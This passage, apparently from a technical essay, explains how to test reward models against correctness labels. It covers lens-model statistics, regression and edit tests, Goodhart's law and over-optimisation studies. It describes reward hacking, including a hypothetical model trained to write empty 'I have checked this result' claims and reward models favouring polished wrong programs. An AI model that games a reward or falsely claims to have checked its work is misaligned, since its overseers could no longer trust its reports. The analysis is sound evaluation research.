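Psychologists have long made this comparison for human judges. *The Reality of "Real-Life" Neuroscience* explains it with an observer who guesses a stranger's age from cues such as wrinkles or grey hair. The correlation between a cue and the true age is the cue's ecological validity. The correlation between the cue and the observer's guess is cue utilization, and the match between the guess and the true age is achievement. The psychologist Egon Brunswik set out this model in 1952 and pictured the cues as a lens between the observer and the thing observed. For a reward model, correctness takes the place of the age, the features are the cues, and the score is the guess.

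Kenneth Hammond and colleagues turned the picture into statistics in 1964. As *Brunswik's fundamental principle explained* sets out, their version consists of two regressions on the same cues:

$$Y_e=\sum_j \beta_{e,j}X_j+\epsilon_e \qquad\qquad Y_i=\sum_j \beta_{i,j}X_j+\epsilon_i$$

Here $Y_e$ is the truth, $Y_i$ is the individual's judgment and the $X_j$ are the cues. The $\beta_e$ weights show what each cue is worth, and the $\beta_i$ weights show how much the judge makes of it. The lens model equation combines the two regressions:

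$$r_a = G\,R_e R_s + C\sqrt{1-R_e^2}\,\sqrt{1-R_s^2}$$

Achievement, $r_a$, depends on how well the cues predict the truth ($R_e$), how well they predict the judgments ($R_s$), and how closely the two sets of predictions agree ($G$). The last term in the equation covers anything the judge gets right or wrong for reasons outside the listed cues. *A Critical Meta-Analysis of Lens Model Studies in Human Judgment and Decision-Making* gives the example of physicians who estimated from biopsy slides how long patients with Hodgkin's disease would live. Their estimates could be poor because the slides contain little information about survival (low $R_e$), because the physicians weighed the same signs differently from one slide to the next (low $R_s$), or because they consistently relied on the wrong signs (low $G$).

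Suppose a reward model scores the 400 answers by giving one point for a self-check and one for length. The two features determine the score completely, so $R_s$ is 1. They predict correctness with an $R_e$ of 0.34, the square root of the R-squared of 0.118. The agreement $G$ is 0.84, so the reward model's achievement is 0.29. Achievement would be 0.34 if the reward model gave no point for length, so including that point lowers it by about a sixth.

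The equation does not identify length as the problem. *Path Models of Vocal Emotion Communication* points out that the equation does not include the weights of individual cues, though researchers sometimes examine them as well. These weights are the main interest for a reward model, but the weights for predicting correctness and the reward model's own weights are in different units. In the example, the weights for predicting correctness are 1.5 for a self-check and 0 for length, in log-odds, and the reward model's weights are 1 and 1, in points. Doubling every weight in a score leaves the ranking of answers unchanged, so a developer who wants to rank answers should compare the ratios between weights within each set.

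In *Whose Alignment?*, Weller and Barkett (2026) avoid the problem of units by treating each set of weights as a direction and measuring the angle between two directions. A cosine of 1 means that the weights have identical proportions, and 0 means that they are unrelated. On 1,000 fair-trial cases from the European Court of Human Rights, the cosines between ten language models' weights and the court's ranged from −0.21 to 0.84, and models with closer weights reached the court's verdict more often. On 600 credit applications, five models' decisions were easy to predict from the applicants' details, but the models consistently relied on the wrong things. Their weights had almost nothing in common with the bank's, and their accuracy was close to guessing. Correctness labels for mathematics are a better standard than the one in this study, which uses another decision-maker's past decisions that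 may be biased or mistaken.

### Measuring sensitivity by regression

One way to measure a reward model's sensitivity to features is to collect ordinary answers, score them, and regress the scores on the answers' features. Revel and colleagues did this with Anthropic's dataset of 160,800 pairs of conversations. GPT-4 Turbo marked each conversation for 19 features, including helpfulness and harmlessness, which the data were meant to teach, and 17 others, such as eloquence and positive sentiment. The regression had a separate intercept for each prompt, just as the model of correctness has one for each question. The earlier version of the reward model scored eloquent text 1.40 points higher than other text, and the later version scored it 0.81 points higher, on a scale from −8.5 to 6.2.

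This study measures only how much the reward model's score responds to a feature. The dataset records which response people preferred, and most of its conversations have no correct answer, so it can't show whether eloquence deserves 0.81 points. Disagreement with the raters is also weak evidence that the reward model is wrong. The later reward model ranked the pair differently from the human rater 26% of the time. GPT-4 Turbo's own labels agreed with the rater in 86% of the pairs that both versions of the reward model ranked as the rater did, but in only 34% of the pairs that both ranked the other way. Either GPT-4 Turbo and the reward model share a mistake, or the human labels are often doubtful.

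The coefficient for eloquence may also include some of the reward for being accurate, because the regression leaves accuracy out.

### Measuring sensitivity by editing answers

The alternative is to change one feature of an answer and score it again. Fein and colleagues did this with hedging, comparing "The answer is" with "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is", followed by the same answer. When the correct answer had the hedge and the wrong answer didn't, the accuracy of their five reward models dropped by an average of 22.6%. The wording must be responsible for the drop, since the answers were unchanged.

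Fein and colleagues also added a suggestion from the user to questions that a reward model could already answer correctly. When the suggestion was wrong, the reward models sided with it on 24% to 63% of the questions. This shows how sensitive the reward models are to agreement with the user. How well agreement predicts correctness depends on how often real users are right, which the experiment can't show because the researchers wrote the suggestions. If users' guesses are usually correct, agreement predicts correctness and deserves some weight when the reward model is unsure, though hardly enough to overturn an answer it would otherwise get right.

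The same limit applies to any edited dataset. If an experimenter adds a hedge to every answer, right or wrong, hedging cannot predict correctness in that dataset. Measuring whether hedging predicts error requires unedited model answers.

Edits also rarely change only the intended feature. A language model asked to delete a self-check may tidy the grammar as well. Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024), in *RATE*, correct for this by rewriting twice. Suppose an answer with a self-check scores 3.0, and the version with the self-check removed scores 3.2 because the rewriter also improved the prose. The self-check appears to lower the score by 0.2 points. The rewriter then puts the self-check back, and the new version scores 3.9. Both rewritten versions have the improved prose, so the difference between them, 0.7 points, is a better estimate of how much the self-check raises the score. The correction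 assumes that the second rewrite doesn't improve the prose much further.

*RewardExplainer* has a language model propose a behaviour that might explain why one answer outscored another, then tests the proposal with two edits. Adding the behaviour to the lower-scoring answer should raise its score, and removing it from the higher-scoring answer should lower that score. For one reward model, GPT-4o's proposals passed the first test 46% of the time, the second 44% of the time and both only 36% of the time. After a smaller model was trained on the results of such tests, its proposals passed both 48% of the time. A plausible, visible difference between a high-scoring and a low-scoring answer is therefore often not what moved the score. *RewardExplainer* measures the reward model's sensitivity to a behaviour but not the behaviour's predictive value, because the researchers identify suspected faults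 by judging which behaviours seem unrelated to quality.

Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *DynaCF*, make simpler edits by rule, such as neutralising formatting or stock phrases in the preferred answer of a training pair. They measure how far the edit changes the preferred answer's lead over the rejected one and how often it reverses the ranking:

$$s=\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\left|m-m_k\right|+\mu\,\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\mathbb{1}[m_k<0]$$

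Here $m$ is the original lead, $m_k$ is the lead after edit $k$, $K$ is the number of edits, and $\mu$ sets the penalty for a reversal. During training, pairs with a high $s$ count for less. When Liu and colleagues measured sensitivity once, before training, accuracy on a set of test comparisons fell from 69.0% to 66.4%, but it rose to 73.1% when they kept measuring sensitivity as the reward model changed. A sensitivity figure for one version of a reward model may therefore be misleading for the next.

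The formula does not include a feature's predictive value. It discounts a pair just as much for a surface feature that predicts a correct answer as for one that predicts nothing, and because it uses an absolute value, it does not show whether the feature raises or lowers the reward. Liu and colleagues concede that their edits may occasionally change useful information, in which case a large $s$ could mean that the reward model was responding to a real loss of information.

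### When regression and edits disagree

In the second set of 400 answers, 150 of the 200 long answers show their working, compared with 50 of the 200 short ones. Suppose a reward model gives two points for shown working and ignores length. Long answers then score one point more on average, so a regression on length alone gives length a weight of one point. But padding an answer with extra words does not change its score, so length does not cause the difference.

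Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, one of the reward models that Fein and colleagues tested, appears to show such a disagreement. It penalised the wordy version of a correct answer in the experiment with school mathematics, but its scores correlated positively with length (0.27) on the varied prompts of RewardBench 2. Longer responses to those prompts may have been better in ways that raised their scores. Other explanations are possible, because the two results come from different kinds of questions and the correlation pools answers to different prompts.

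Edits show more reliably what the reward model responds to, and so what a language model could gain by changing its style. Regression has the advantage of using the same natural answers that supply the correctness labels. If a developer uses the same controls in the regressions for score and correctness, an omitted feature such as completeness will affect both. When edits and regression agree, the developer can be fairly certain of the reward model's sensitivity to the feature. If regression gives the feature a large weight but careful edits to it don't change the score, the developer has most likely left out of the regression whatever the reward model is actually rewarding.

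### Four possible outcomes

Putting sensitivity next to incremental validity gives four cases that a developer would treat differently:

| Effect of the feature on the score | What the feature predicts, given the controls | What to conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Raises it | Correct answers | The feature has earned some weight, but perhaps not as much as it gets |
| Raises it | Nothing | The weight is unearned |
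| Raises it | Errors | The reward model favours worse answers |
| None | Correct answers | The reward model is missing useful information |

The table also covers penalties, because a penalty for length is a reward for brevity. In the first 400-answer example, a reward for length belongs in the second row. On the programming questions in *Preference Proxy Evaluations*, where the longer program was usually the wrong one, a reward for length would probably belong in the third row.

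### Checking for overpayment

The table leaves out the size of the weight. A self-check might deserve one point and receive three. A developer can test for this directly by predicting correctness from the reward model's score and the feature together:

$$\log\frac{P(Y_{ij}=1)}{P(Y_{ij}=0)}=\alpha_i+\lambda R_{ij}+\delta F_{ij}$$

$R_{ij}$ is the score of answer $j$ to question $i$, $F_{ij}$ is the feature and $\alpha_i$ is the question's intercept. The coefficient $\delta$ is negative if, among answers with the same score, those with the feature are correct less often than those without it. The reward model then gives the feature too much weight. A positive $\delta$ means that it gives the feature too little. $\delta$ would be zero if the score contained, in the right proportion, everything that the feature could reveal about correctness.

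Here are the 400 answers again, scored with one point for a self-check and one for length:

| Score | Long answers | Short answers |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 120 with a self-check, 75% correct | none |
| 1 | 80 without a self-check, 40% correct | 40 with a self-check, 75% correct |
| 0 | none | 160 without a self-check, 40% correct |

The reward model gives all 120 answers in the middle row the same score, but the short ones are correct 75% of the time and the long ones only 40%. Fitting the equation with length as the feature gives a $\lambda$ of 1.5 and a $\delta$ of −1.5. The reward model therefore gives long answers $-\delta/\lambda = 1$ point too many, and subtracting that point from every long answer leaves a score that depends only on the self-check. With the self-check as the feature, $\delta$ is +1.5, so the reward model gives it too little weight. $\lambda$ is then zero, because the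 rest of the score depends only on length, which doesn't help predict correctness once the self-check is known.

This check controls for the reward model's score to find out whether equally scored answers are equally good. Controlling for the score would be a mistake if the aim were to find out whether the feature predicts correctness. In the earlier example of raters who liked headings, comparing only approved answers was misleading about whether headings predict correctness, but it correctly showed that the raters gave headings too much credit.

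A feature can still appear overweighted because it is correlated with another feature that is. Suppose 80% of the long answers and 20% of the short ones have headings, which affect neither correctness nor the score. Of the answers with a score of 1, those with headings are correct 44% of the time and those without 63%. The reward model appears to give headings too much weight, although it gives them none, because most of the answers with headings are long. The difference disappears once the developer adds length to the equation. The check should therefore include all the features that the reward model might weight wrongly.

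A positive $\delta$ is also harder to interpret than a negative one. If a reward model gives self-checks the right number of points but adds a random number to every score, $\delta$ will be positive, which suggests that the model gives self-checks too little weight. Giving them more weight would improve the ranking because the noise would then matter less, but the underlying problem is the noise. The equation also assumes that the log-odds rise linearly with the score. Comparing answers within narrow bands of scores, as in the middle row of the table, avoids this assumption.

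No published study appears to have reported this check for a reward model, but Fein and colleagues came close. They found a direction in each reward model's internal activity that separated wordy correct answers from concise ones, and cancelled it out to remove the influence of length. On new mathematics questions with 64 candidate answers each, the average size of the correlation between length and score, among answers to the same question, fell from 0.076 to 0.007. The accuracy of the top-scoring answers rose from 62.1% to 62.8%. Accuracy should have fallen if the response to length had been helping the reward models find correct answers, so these figures suggest the weight on length was at best useless. However, length had little influence to begin with, and the averages combine reward models that favoured wordiness with others that favoured brevity.

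### A reward that never mentions correctness

*Uncovering the Turing Test's Latent Signal* (2026) separates correctness from surface features in the scores themselves in the most detail. The researchers trained a small language model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, to write answers that a stronger one, DeepSeek V4 Flash, would mistake for its own. The reward was the logarithm of the probability that DeepSeek classified the answer as its own. They used four kinds of checkable question: CommonsenseQA (everyday reasoning), GSM8K (school mathematics), KodCode (Python programs) and Spider (database queries).

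DeepSeek never received the correct answers, and its instructions were about authorship, so the reward could easily have been for style. To test this, the researchers measured 22 surface features of every training answer, including length, bullet points, numbered steps and hedging words. They predicted the reward on held-out questions with and without these features, and with and without the correctness label. Separately, they edited 100 correct answers to each kind of question, either introducing an error or adding a harmless line at the start.

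| | CommonsenseQA | GSM8K | KodCode | Spider |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gain in R-squared from adding correctness to the surface features | 0.14 | 0.19 | 0.15 | 0.20 |
| Gain in R-squared from adding the surface features to correctness | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| Correlation of reward and correctness within questions, with the surface features held fixed | 0.16 | 0.38 | 0.28 | 0.40 |
| Fall in reward after introducing an error | 1.25 | 2.51 | 2.81 | 4.28 |
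| Size of the change in reward after adding a harmless line | 0.67 | 0.78 | 0.60 | 0.57 |

The first two rows show that correctness accounts for much more of the reward than the surface features do. They cover the sensitivity half of the comparison and control for correctness, which the regression by Revel and colleagues did not do. The result makes a large, general reward for style unlikely. But a gain for 22 features together doesn't show which of them matter or in which direction, and a rare but heavily rewarded feature would hardly affect it. One of the 22 is whether the checking program could read the answer, which overlaps with the correctness label because unreadable answers count as wrong.

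The third row shows a weaker relationship between reward and correctness. On CommonsenseQA, a correlation of 0.16 means correctness accounts for under 3% of the remaining variation among answers to the same question. Much of the 0.14 in the first row may therefore come from differences between questions, with easy questions getting both more correct answers and higher rewards. Training compares answers to the same question, so the figure of under 3% is more relevant.

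Correlation is symmetric, so the third row also shows that the reward predicts correctness even after accounting for the surface features. This supports the reward but doesn't show that any of the features predicts correctness. A researcher could test that with the same data, since each training run produced 8,000 labelled answers, eight per question. They could predict correctness from the 22 features, then repeat the prediction with the reward included, to see which features the reward gives too much weight.

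The edits support the regression results. On GSM8K, introducing an error divided the probability that DeepSeek claimed the answer by about twelve, while adding the harmless line changed it by about a factor of two. The comparison has weaknesses, which the researchers partly acknowledge. On CommonsenseQA and GSM8K, the edit changed only the final answer, which then contradicted the working above it, and DeepSeek may have reacted to the contradiction. The figures for the harmless line ignore direction, so random fluctuations add to them. A single added line is also a poor test of style in general, since an answer three times as long might have produced a much larger change.

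### Useful information that goes unrewarded

The fourth outcome, a useful feature that has no effect on the score, is easy to overlook because researchers usually start from features that move the score. It can occur even when a model easily detects the feature. Zhang, Jiang and Lu (2026), in *What Counts as Evidence?*, gave 13 language models conflicting reports from two sources, one with a better record than the other. They asked separately which source had the better record and which report to accept, then swapped the records. Qwen3.8-27B identified the better source 99.5% of the time, but the swap made no difference to which report it accepted. GPT-6 Sol identified the better source every time and changed its choice every time. These are chat models, but the result is a reason for caution with reward models too. Finding that a reward model internally represents a feature, or can answer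 questions about it, does not show that the feature affects its scores.

A model can also be right to ignore a feature that predicts the label. In *Auditing Failure Attribution*, Xu and Gao (2026) studied language models that read the log of a failed AI agent and name the step where it went wrong. In 310 of the 311 logs from one system, the agent's written reasoning stopped at the faulty step because of how the benchmark's builders had inserted the errors. Choosing the last step with reasoning was therefore right 99.7% of the time, while GPT-4.1 was right 58.8% of the time. To test which models used this cue, Xu and Gao added plausible reasoning to the later steps, which moved the cue but not the error. Models fine-tuned on the benchmark's labels, which had scored almost perfectly, lost between 31 and 99 percentage points. GPT-4.1 lost 4 and Claude Sonnet 5 lost 9. GPT-4.1 gave little weight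 to a feature that predicted the labels almost perfectly, but that feature would be useless on failures that nobody had inserted.

Some reward models for mathematics may neglect a more important feature, whether a solution fits the question. Xu, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality*, had a language model write 16 solutions to each problem and used a reward model to pick one. Average accuracy over four sets of problems was 67.4%, compared with 64.4% without the reward model. When they showed the reward model only the solutions, accuracy was still 67.2%. When they paired the solutions with the wrong questions, it fell to 64.7%. The reward model does react to a question that contradicts the solution, but it picks solutions almost as accurately when it sees no question. Xu and colleagues conclude that such models mainly judge whether a solution is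 coherent.

This shows how sensitive the reward model is to whether a solution fits the problem, but not how well fit predicts correctness. Although a perfect solution to a different problem is wrong, the 16 solutions all came from one model attempting the same problem, and most of them probably addressed it. If fit hardly varies among the candidates, it can't predict much about which of them are correct, and a reward model that ignores it loses little accuracy. A developer could test this by having people mark the solutions that misread the problem, then checking whether they are wrong more often than other solutions with the same score.

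## What happens to a predictive feature when it is optimised

The tests so far use answers that a model wrote before anyone rewarded it for the feature being tested. Training on a reward model's scores makes high-scoring features more common, and a feature that predicted correctness in the old answers may not predict it in the new ones.

### An empty self-check

In the first 400-answer example, the 160 answers with a self-check are correct 75% of the time and the other 240 are correct 40% of the time. The reward model gives one point for a self-check and one for length. Suppose each self-check in the original answers reports a check that the model really made, but training then teaches the model to write "I have checked this result" in answers that it hasn't checked. The sentence doesn't change any final answer, so 54% of the 400 answers are correct at every stage:

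| Empty sentences added | Correct among answers that claim a check | Correct among the rest | R-squared of the claim | Mean score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 75% | 40% | 0.118 | 0.90 |
| 60 | 65% | 40% | 0.065 | 1.05 |
| 120 | 60% | 40% | 0.034 | 1.20 |
| 180 | 56% | 40% | 0.014 | 1.35 |
| 240 | 54% | none left | 0 | 1.50 |

The mean score rises by 0.6 points, but the answers don't improve. By the end, every answer includes a claim that the work was checked, so nobody can use that claim to tell right answers from wrong ones.

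The reward model also becomes worse at choosing among answers. Suppose a developer samples four answers and keeps the one with the highest score, breaking ties at random. Before the change, that answer is correct 69% of the time. Afterwards, the scores differ only because of length, and it is correct 60% of the time.

The test result for length changes too. Length originally added nothing to the prediction once the self-check was known. When every answer claims a check, controlling for the claim has no effect, and long answers are again correct 14 percentage points more often than short ones. A developer who ran the test only at this stage would conclude that length has incremental validity.

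Training might instead teach the model to check more. If checking made the 160 answers more accurate, and it works equally well on the rest, then 75% of all the answers would be correct. The mean score would again be 1.50, the same as when the model adds empty sentences, so the score could not be used to tell the two outcomes apart.

Checking an answer can help make it correct, but a claim to have checked is only correlated with correctness. The model may also have checked its work mainly when it had found a simple method, which made the answer both easier to check and more likely to be right. Checking the other 240 answers would then help less than the 35-point difference suggests. The original 400 answers look the same in all these cases, so a developer cannot predict from any regression on them what rewarding self-checks will do.

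### Why a reward needs causal knowledge

*Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise* (Miller, Milli and Hardt, 2019) studies this problem for people who adapt to a decision rule. In its example, a software company screens job applicants partly by their contributions to open-source projects. If contributing makes people better programmers, the rule encourages applicants to improve. But if good programmers just tend to contribute more, applicants can add contributions without gaining skill. The company might see the same correlation between contributions and skill in both cases.

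They define the improvement that a rule $f$ brings about as

$$I(f)=\mathbb{E}[Y_{\text{after adapting to }f}]-\mathbb{E}[Y],$$

where $Y$ is the quality that the rule is meant to promote. They call the result improvement if $I(f)$ is positive and gaming otherwise. With correctness as $Y$, the empty sentences give an $I(f)$ of zero, and successful checking of all 400 answers gives 0.21.

Miller and colleagues then prove that finding a rule with a positive $I(f)$ is as hard as finding out what causes what. Suppose a researcher knows which variables are directly connected but not which way the causation runs. If they had a procedure that always found a rule that causes improvement, or reported that none exists, they could work out every direction by running it once per connection. The proof assumes that changing a cause in the right way can always improve its effect. Observational data, such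 as a table of features and correctness labels, generally can't settle these directions. Experiments can reveal causes, so Miller and colleagues don't conclude that the problem is hopeless.

Rewarding a feature that doesn't cause quality can still help, depending on what is easiest to change. In another of their examples, $x$ raises quality and $z$ merely reflects it, but the rule rewards only $z$. For self-checks, $x$ could be the amount of checking and $z$ the number of checks that the answer reports. Changing the two by $a_x$ and $a_z$ costs

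$$\tfrac12\left(C_{11}a_x^2+2C_{12}a_xa_z+C_{22}a_z^2\right).$$

Under their assumptions, the best response raises quality by $-C_{12}$. If $C_{12}$ is −0.5, raising $x$ and $z$ together takes less effort than raising them separately, and quality rises by 0.5. If $C_{12}$ is zero, quality stays the same. If it is 0.5, raising them together takes more effort, and quality falls by 0.5.

Whether a language model learns a behaviour probably depends on how hard it is for training to find and reinforce it. A model that nearly always reports a check straight after making one might learn to do both together. But reporting a check without making one is shorter and gets the same reward.

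Different processes can also produce the same text. *Learning under Imitative Strategic Behavior with Unforeseeable Outcomes* (2024) argues against classifying observable features as causal or non-causal, because people often change them by acting on something unobserved, which may or may not affect the outcome. A model may write a line such as "substituting x = 4 gives 17, as required" after doing the calculation, or only by imitating the form of one. Whether more of these lines would mean more correct answers depends on which process training strengthens.

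### Goodhart's law

In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart remarked that statistical regularities tend to collapse when people use them for control. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways that optimising a measure can break its connection with the goal.

The mildest form of Goodhart's law, called "regressional" Goodhart, occurs with any imperfect measure. If a score is the sum of quality and random noise, choosing the answer with the highest score favours high noise as well as high quality. When quality and noise are normally distributed with equal variance, an answer that scores four points above average is, on average, only two points better in quality. The score overstates the gain, but choosing the highest score is still the best policy.

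In "extremal" Goodhart, optimisation pushes a feature to values where its old relationship with accuracy no longer holds. Longer answers may be more accurate between 100 and 500 words because they show their working, but an answer of 3,000 words may be long because the model's reasoning became confused.

"Causal" Goodhart covers interventions that break the connection between a measure and its goal. The empty self-check fits one type, which Manheim and Garrabrant call metric manipulation. Someone sets the measure directly without advancing the goal, like a teacher who raises grades without teaching anything.

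"Adversarial" Goodhart involves another agent with different goals. One version is the cobra effect, named after a story that a British bounty on dead cobras in colonial India led people to breed the snakes. In the simple model of this effect, the agent changes something that influences the measure but was constant or unobserved in the original data. Training can have the same result without intent to deceive. The original 400 answers contained no false claims of checking, so they could not be used to predict how the reward model would score such claims.

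### Features that predict but are easy to change

Research on image classifiers makes a similar distinction. A small change to a photograph, invisible to people, can make a classifier mistake a dog for a cat. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argue that these mistakes come from patterns that do predict the right label but that a tiny change can reverse. They call a feature $f$ useful if it correlates with the label $y$, which is +1 or −1, and robustly useful if the correlation survives the worst change $\delta$ from an allowed set:

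$$\mathbb{E}[y\,f(x)]\ge\rho>0 \qquad\qquad \mathbb{E}\Big[\inf_{\delta}\,y\,f(x+\delta)\Big]\ge\gamma>0$$

In the 400-answer example, the self-check has a usefulness of 0.34 under Ilyas and colleagues' scaling. If the empty sentence can be added to answers, the worst case is that all the wrong ones have it and no more of the correct ones do, which lowers the usefulness to −0.39. Of the 304 answers with a claimed check, only 39% are correct, compared with all 96 of the others. Training on the reward would have a less extreme effect, since it would add the sentence to right and wrong answers alike, but it would still destroy the feature's value.

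To show that classifiers rely on these fragile patterns, Ilyas and colleagues altered training images imperceptibly so that an ordinary classifier would assign them to another class, then labelled them with that class. The labels looked wrong to people, but a new classifier trained only on these images still did well on the original test images, so the invisible patterns must have carried real information. Ordinary training rewards any feature that improves prediction, so it doesn't distinguish between fragile and robust features, and neither does incremental validity.

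Later work disputes how general this explanation is. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) argues that useful features should also help a network learn good representations, and questions whether the fragile patterns do this as well as natural features. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) describes changes that fool a classifier by exploiting blind spots in one particular network, without using predictive patterns. Reward models may have such blind spots too. A test of named features would miss them, because the text that exploits them need not contain any of those features.

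### Over-optimisation

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured what happens when optimisation of a reward model goes too far. They let a fixed "gold" reward model take the place of human raters and trained other reward models on its preferences. They then optimised against those reward models with reinforcement learning and best-of-N sampling. The gold score rose at first and later fell. For reinforcement learning, they described the gain with the formula

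$$R(d)=d(\alpha-\beta\log d),$$

where $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence, a measure of how far the model's answers have moved from those it gave originally. Setting the derivative to zero puts the peak at $d=e^{\alpha/\beta-1}$, and the gain is back to zero at $d=e^{\alpha/\beta}$. The best stopping point is therefore about 37% of the way to the point where all the benefit has gone.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) finds that the same formula fits methods that train a language model directly on preferences, without a separate reward model. Models with less capacity relied more on simple features such as length. Correcting for length did not prevent over-optimisation and may have made it worse, so a model may still learn to exploit other faults after one known fault is removed.

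More preference data helps, but slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derive a limit on the gain that is roughly proportional to

$$\sqrt{\min\{\log M,\,K\}},$$

where $M$ is the number of comparisons and $K$ is the permitted KL divergence. Once $K$ exceeds about $\log M$, further optimisation brings no benefit and risks over-optimisation. Ignoring constants, going from a thousand comparisons to a million doubles the useful amount of optimisation and raises the attainable gain by 41%. Aouad and colleagues tested the formula with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and up to 300,000 comparisons, and it explained 97% to 99% of the variation in the results.

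In these experiments with a gold model, "true quality" means that model's score. If the model scores long answers too highly, padding an answer counts as a real improvement. Checkable tasks avoid this weakness.

### Why the highest scores matter most

Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, study over-optimisation on checkable tasks with best-of-N sampling. They rank the answers to each question by score, from $u=0$ for the lowest to $u=1$ for the highest, and let $Q(u)$ be the share of correct answers at each rank. The accuracy of best-of-N is then

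$$V(N)=\int_0^1 Q(u)\,N u^{N-1}\,du.$$

The factor $Nu^{N-1}$ shows how often the winning answer comes from each rank. The winner comes from the top 1% of scores 4% of the time with four candidates, 47% of the time with 64, and 92% of the time with 256.

An average over all answers can therefore hide a serious failure. Suppose the share of correct answers rises steadily from 30% at the lowest scores to almost 80% near the top, but is only 20% in the top 1%. Best-of-N sampling would give these results:

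| Candidates | 1 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 64 | 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kept answer is correct | 54% | 68% | 70% | 68% | 51% | 25% |

Yet the bad 1% lowers the AUC only from 0.67 to 0.66, and it would hardly affect a test of features either. Suppose 16,000 of 40,000 answers contain a self-check, including the 400 with the highest scores. If 20% of those 400 are correct, compared with 75% of the other 15,600, answers with a self-check are still correct 34 percentage points more often than answers without one.

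Gui and colleagues prove that the accuracy of best-of-N can fall only if $Q(u)$ falls somewhere. Whether this happens depends on the reward model's errors. If the score is quality plus a normally distributed error, extra candidates keep helping. If extreme errors are much more common than under a normal distribution, the highest scores mostly reflect errors, and best-of-N eventually does no better than choosing at random. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) likewise proves that optimising a measure can become useless or harmful, depending on how often the measure is far from the goal.

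Errors that are larger for bad answers can do even more harm. In simulations by Gui and colleagues, one reward model with such errors ranked 83% of pairs correctly, but the quality of the chosen answer peaked at 32 candidates and had fallen by 0.6 standard deviations at 512. No finite set of answers can rule out a later fall. Quality can rise up to 256 candidates even if the reward model fails in the top 0.01% of scores.

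### The highest-scored mathematics answers

Gui and colleagues looked for such failures in real reward models by having Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct write 256 answers to each of 500 problems from MATH and 1,319 from GSM8K. Four reward models scored the answers. When the reward models were given both the question and the answer, none showed a statistically clear fall in accuracy as the number of candidate answers grew.

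The researchers also gave the reward models the answers alone. For two of the models, they tried replacing each MATH question with the words "[Question omitted]" or with the wrong question. These are the results for Tulu-3 8B, where the last three columns compare the top 1% of its scores with other answers:

| Input | Pairs ranked correctly | Best number of candidates | Correct answers in the top 1% | Length in the top 1% | Boxed answers in the top 1% |
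|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question and answer | 74% | 64 | +5.4 points | 2% shorter | +8.4 points |
| Answer alone | 58% | 4 | −3.1 points | 3% shorter | −2.6 points |
| Question masked | 70% | 96 | +4.9 points | no clear difference | +6.7 points |
| Wrong question | 61% | 16 | +2.3 points | 3% longer | +2.4 points |

Only the answer-alone version led to a clear failure, with accuracy falling by 6.0 percentage points between 4 and 256 candidates (95% interval 3.2 to 8.8). Masking the question removed the same information without causing a clear fall. The answer-alone version also presented the answer as a message from the user, while the masked version kept it in the assistant's place. Gui and colleagues therefore consider this change of format an important alternative to the missing question as an explanation. With the other reward model, Skywork's Qwen3-4B version, accuracy did not fall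 when the answer was shown alone.

The wrong question lowered Tulu's ranking accuracy more than the masked question did. In the similar experiment by Xu and colleagues, wrong questions did the most damage on the Olympiad Bench and Minerva Math problems.

In the failing condition, the top-scored answers were shorter, contained fewer equation markers and less often had a boxed or otherwise readable final answer, so the features don't suggest a simple preference for long answers. Boxed answers may be associated with correctness partly because the checker looked for a boxed answer to compare with the key. Gui and colleagues caution that these associations only describe the highest-scored answers and don't identify a shortcut that causes the reward model to score them highly.

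### Polished programs that fail

Gui and colleagues also examined 13 reward models on the five benchmarks in *Preference Proxy Evaluations*, with 32 answers per question. For each reward model and benchmark, they compared the accuracy of the four highest-scored answers with the average. The top four did worse in only 6 of the 65 combinations, all of them on the programming questions of MBPP-Plus:

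| Reward model | Pairs ranked correctly | Top four compared with average | Best number of candidates | Accuracy lost by 32 candidates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eurus-RM-7B | 54% | −1.4 points | 2 | 5.9 points |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 51% | −2.8 points | 2 | 4.3 points |
| Nemotron-4-340B-Reward | 48% | −6.8 points | 1 | 7.6 points |
| InternLM2-1.8B | 46% | −3.9 points | 1 | 4.5 points |
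| InternLM2-7B | 45% | −11.4 points | 1 | 17.1 points |
| Starling-RM-7B | 39% | −15.7 points | 1 | 16.5 points |

These failures were visible in ordinary ranking accuracy. All six reward models ranked pairs at about chance level or worse, and ranking accuracy predicted where limiting the number of candidates would help about as well as the top-four measure did. The 32 answers per question were too few to examine the top 1% directly. So far, the evidence that a good average can hide a bad top 1% comes from theory and simulation, not from these reward models.

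The length-only baseline is closer to an example of a hidden failure. Its accuracy in choosing between two answers was close to chance on every benchmark except MBPP-Plus, but the four answers it ranked highest, presumably the longest, were correct less often than average on all five benchmarks. The relationship between length and correctness may be curved, with medium-length answers correct most often. A logistic model with a single term for length could miss this, but adding a squared term or separate length bands would help reveal it.

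Gui and colleagues examined what the six reward models favoured on MBPP-Plus by comparing wrong programs among the four highest-scored answers with other wrong programs. The high-scoring ones were typically 13% longer and slightly more likely to be valid Python, to define the requested function and to include a description of it. They were 13 percentage points more likely to have explanatory text outside the code and 13 points less likely to contain examples or tests. Frick and colleagues had put sample tests in the prompts to clarify ambiguous instructions, so some of the examples may have been copied from the prompts.

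The wrong programs that scored highly were therefore polished. But this comparison includes only wrong programs, so it can't show whether explanatory text or length predicts correctness. The six reward models also scored the same programs, so their agreement doesn't count as six independent findings. Gui and colleagues again warn against interpreting the results causally.

The results also depended on which model wrote the programs. The four answers Eurus ranked highest were 13.0 points more accurate than average when Llama-3-8B-Instruct wrote them, and 12.7 points less accurate when Claude 3 Haiku did. Training changes how a model writes, so a reward model that is safe at the start of training may not stay safe.

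### Retesting under optimisation

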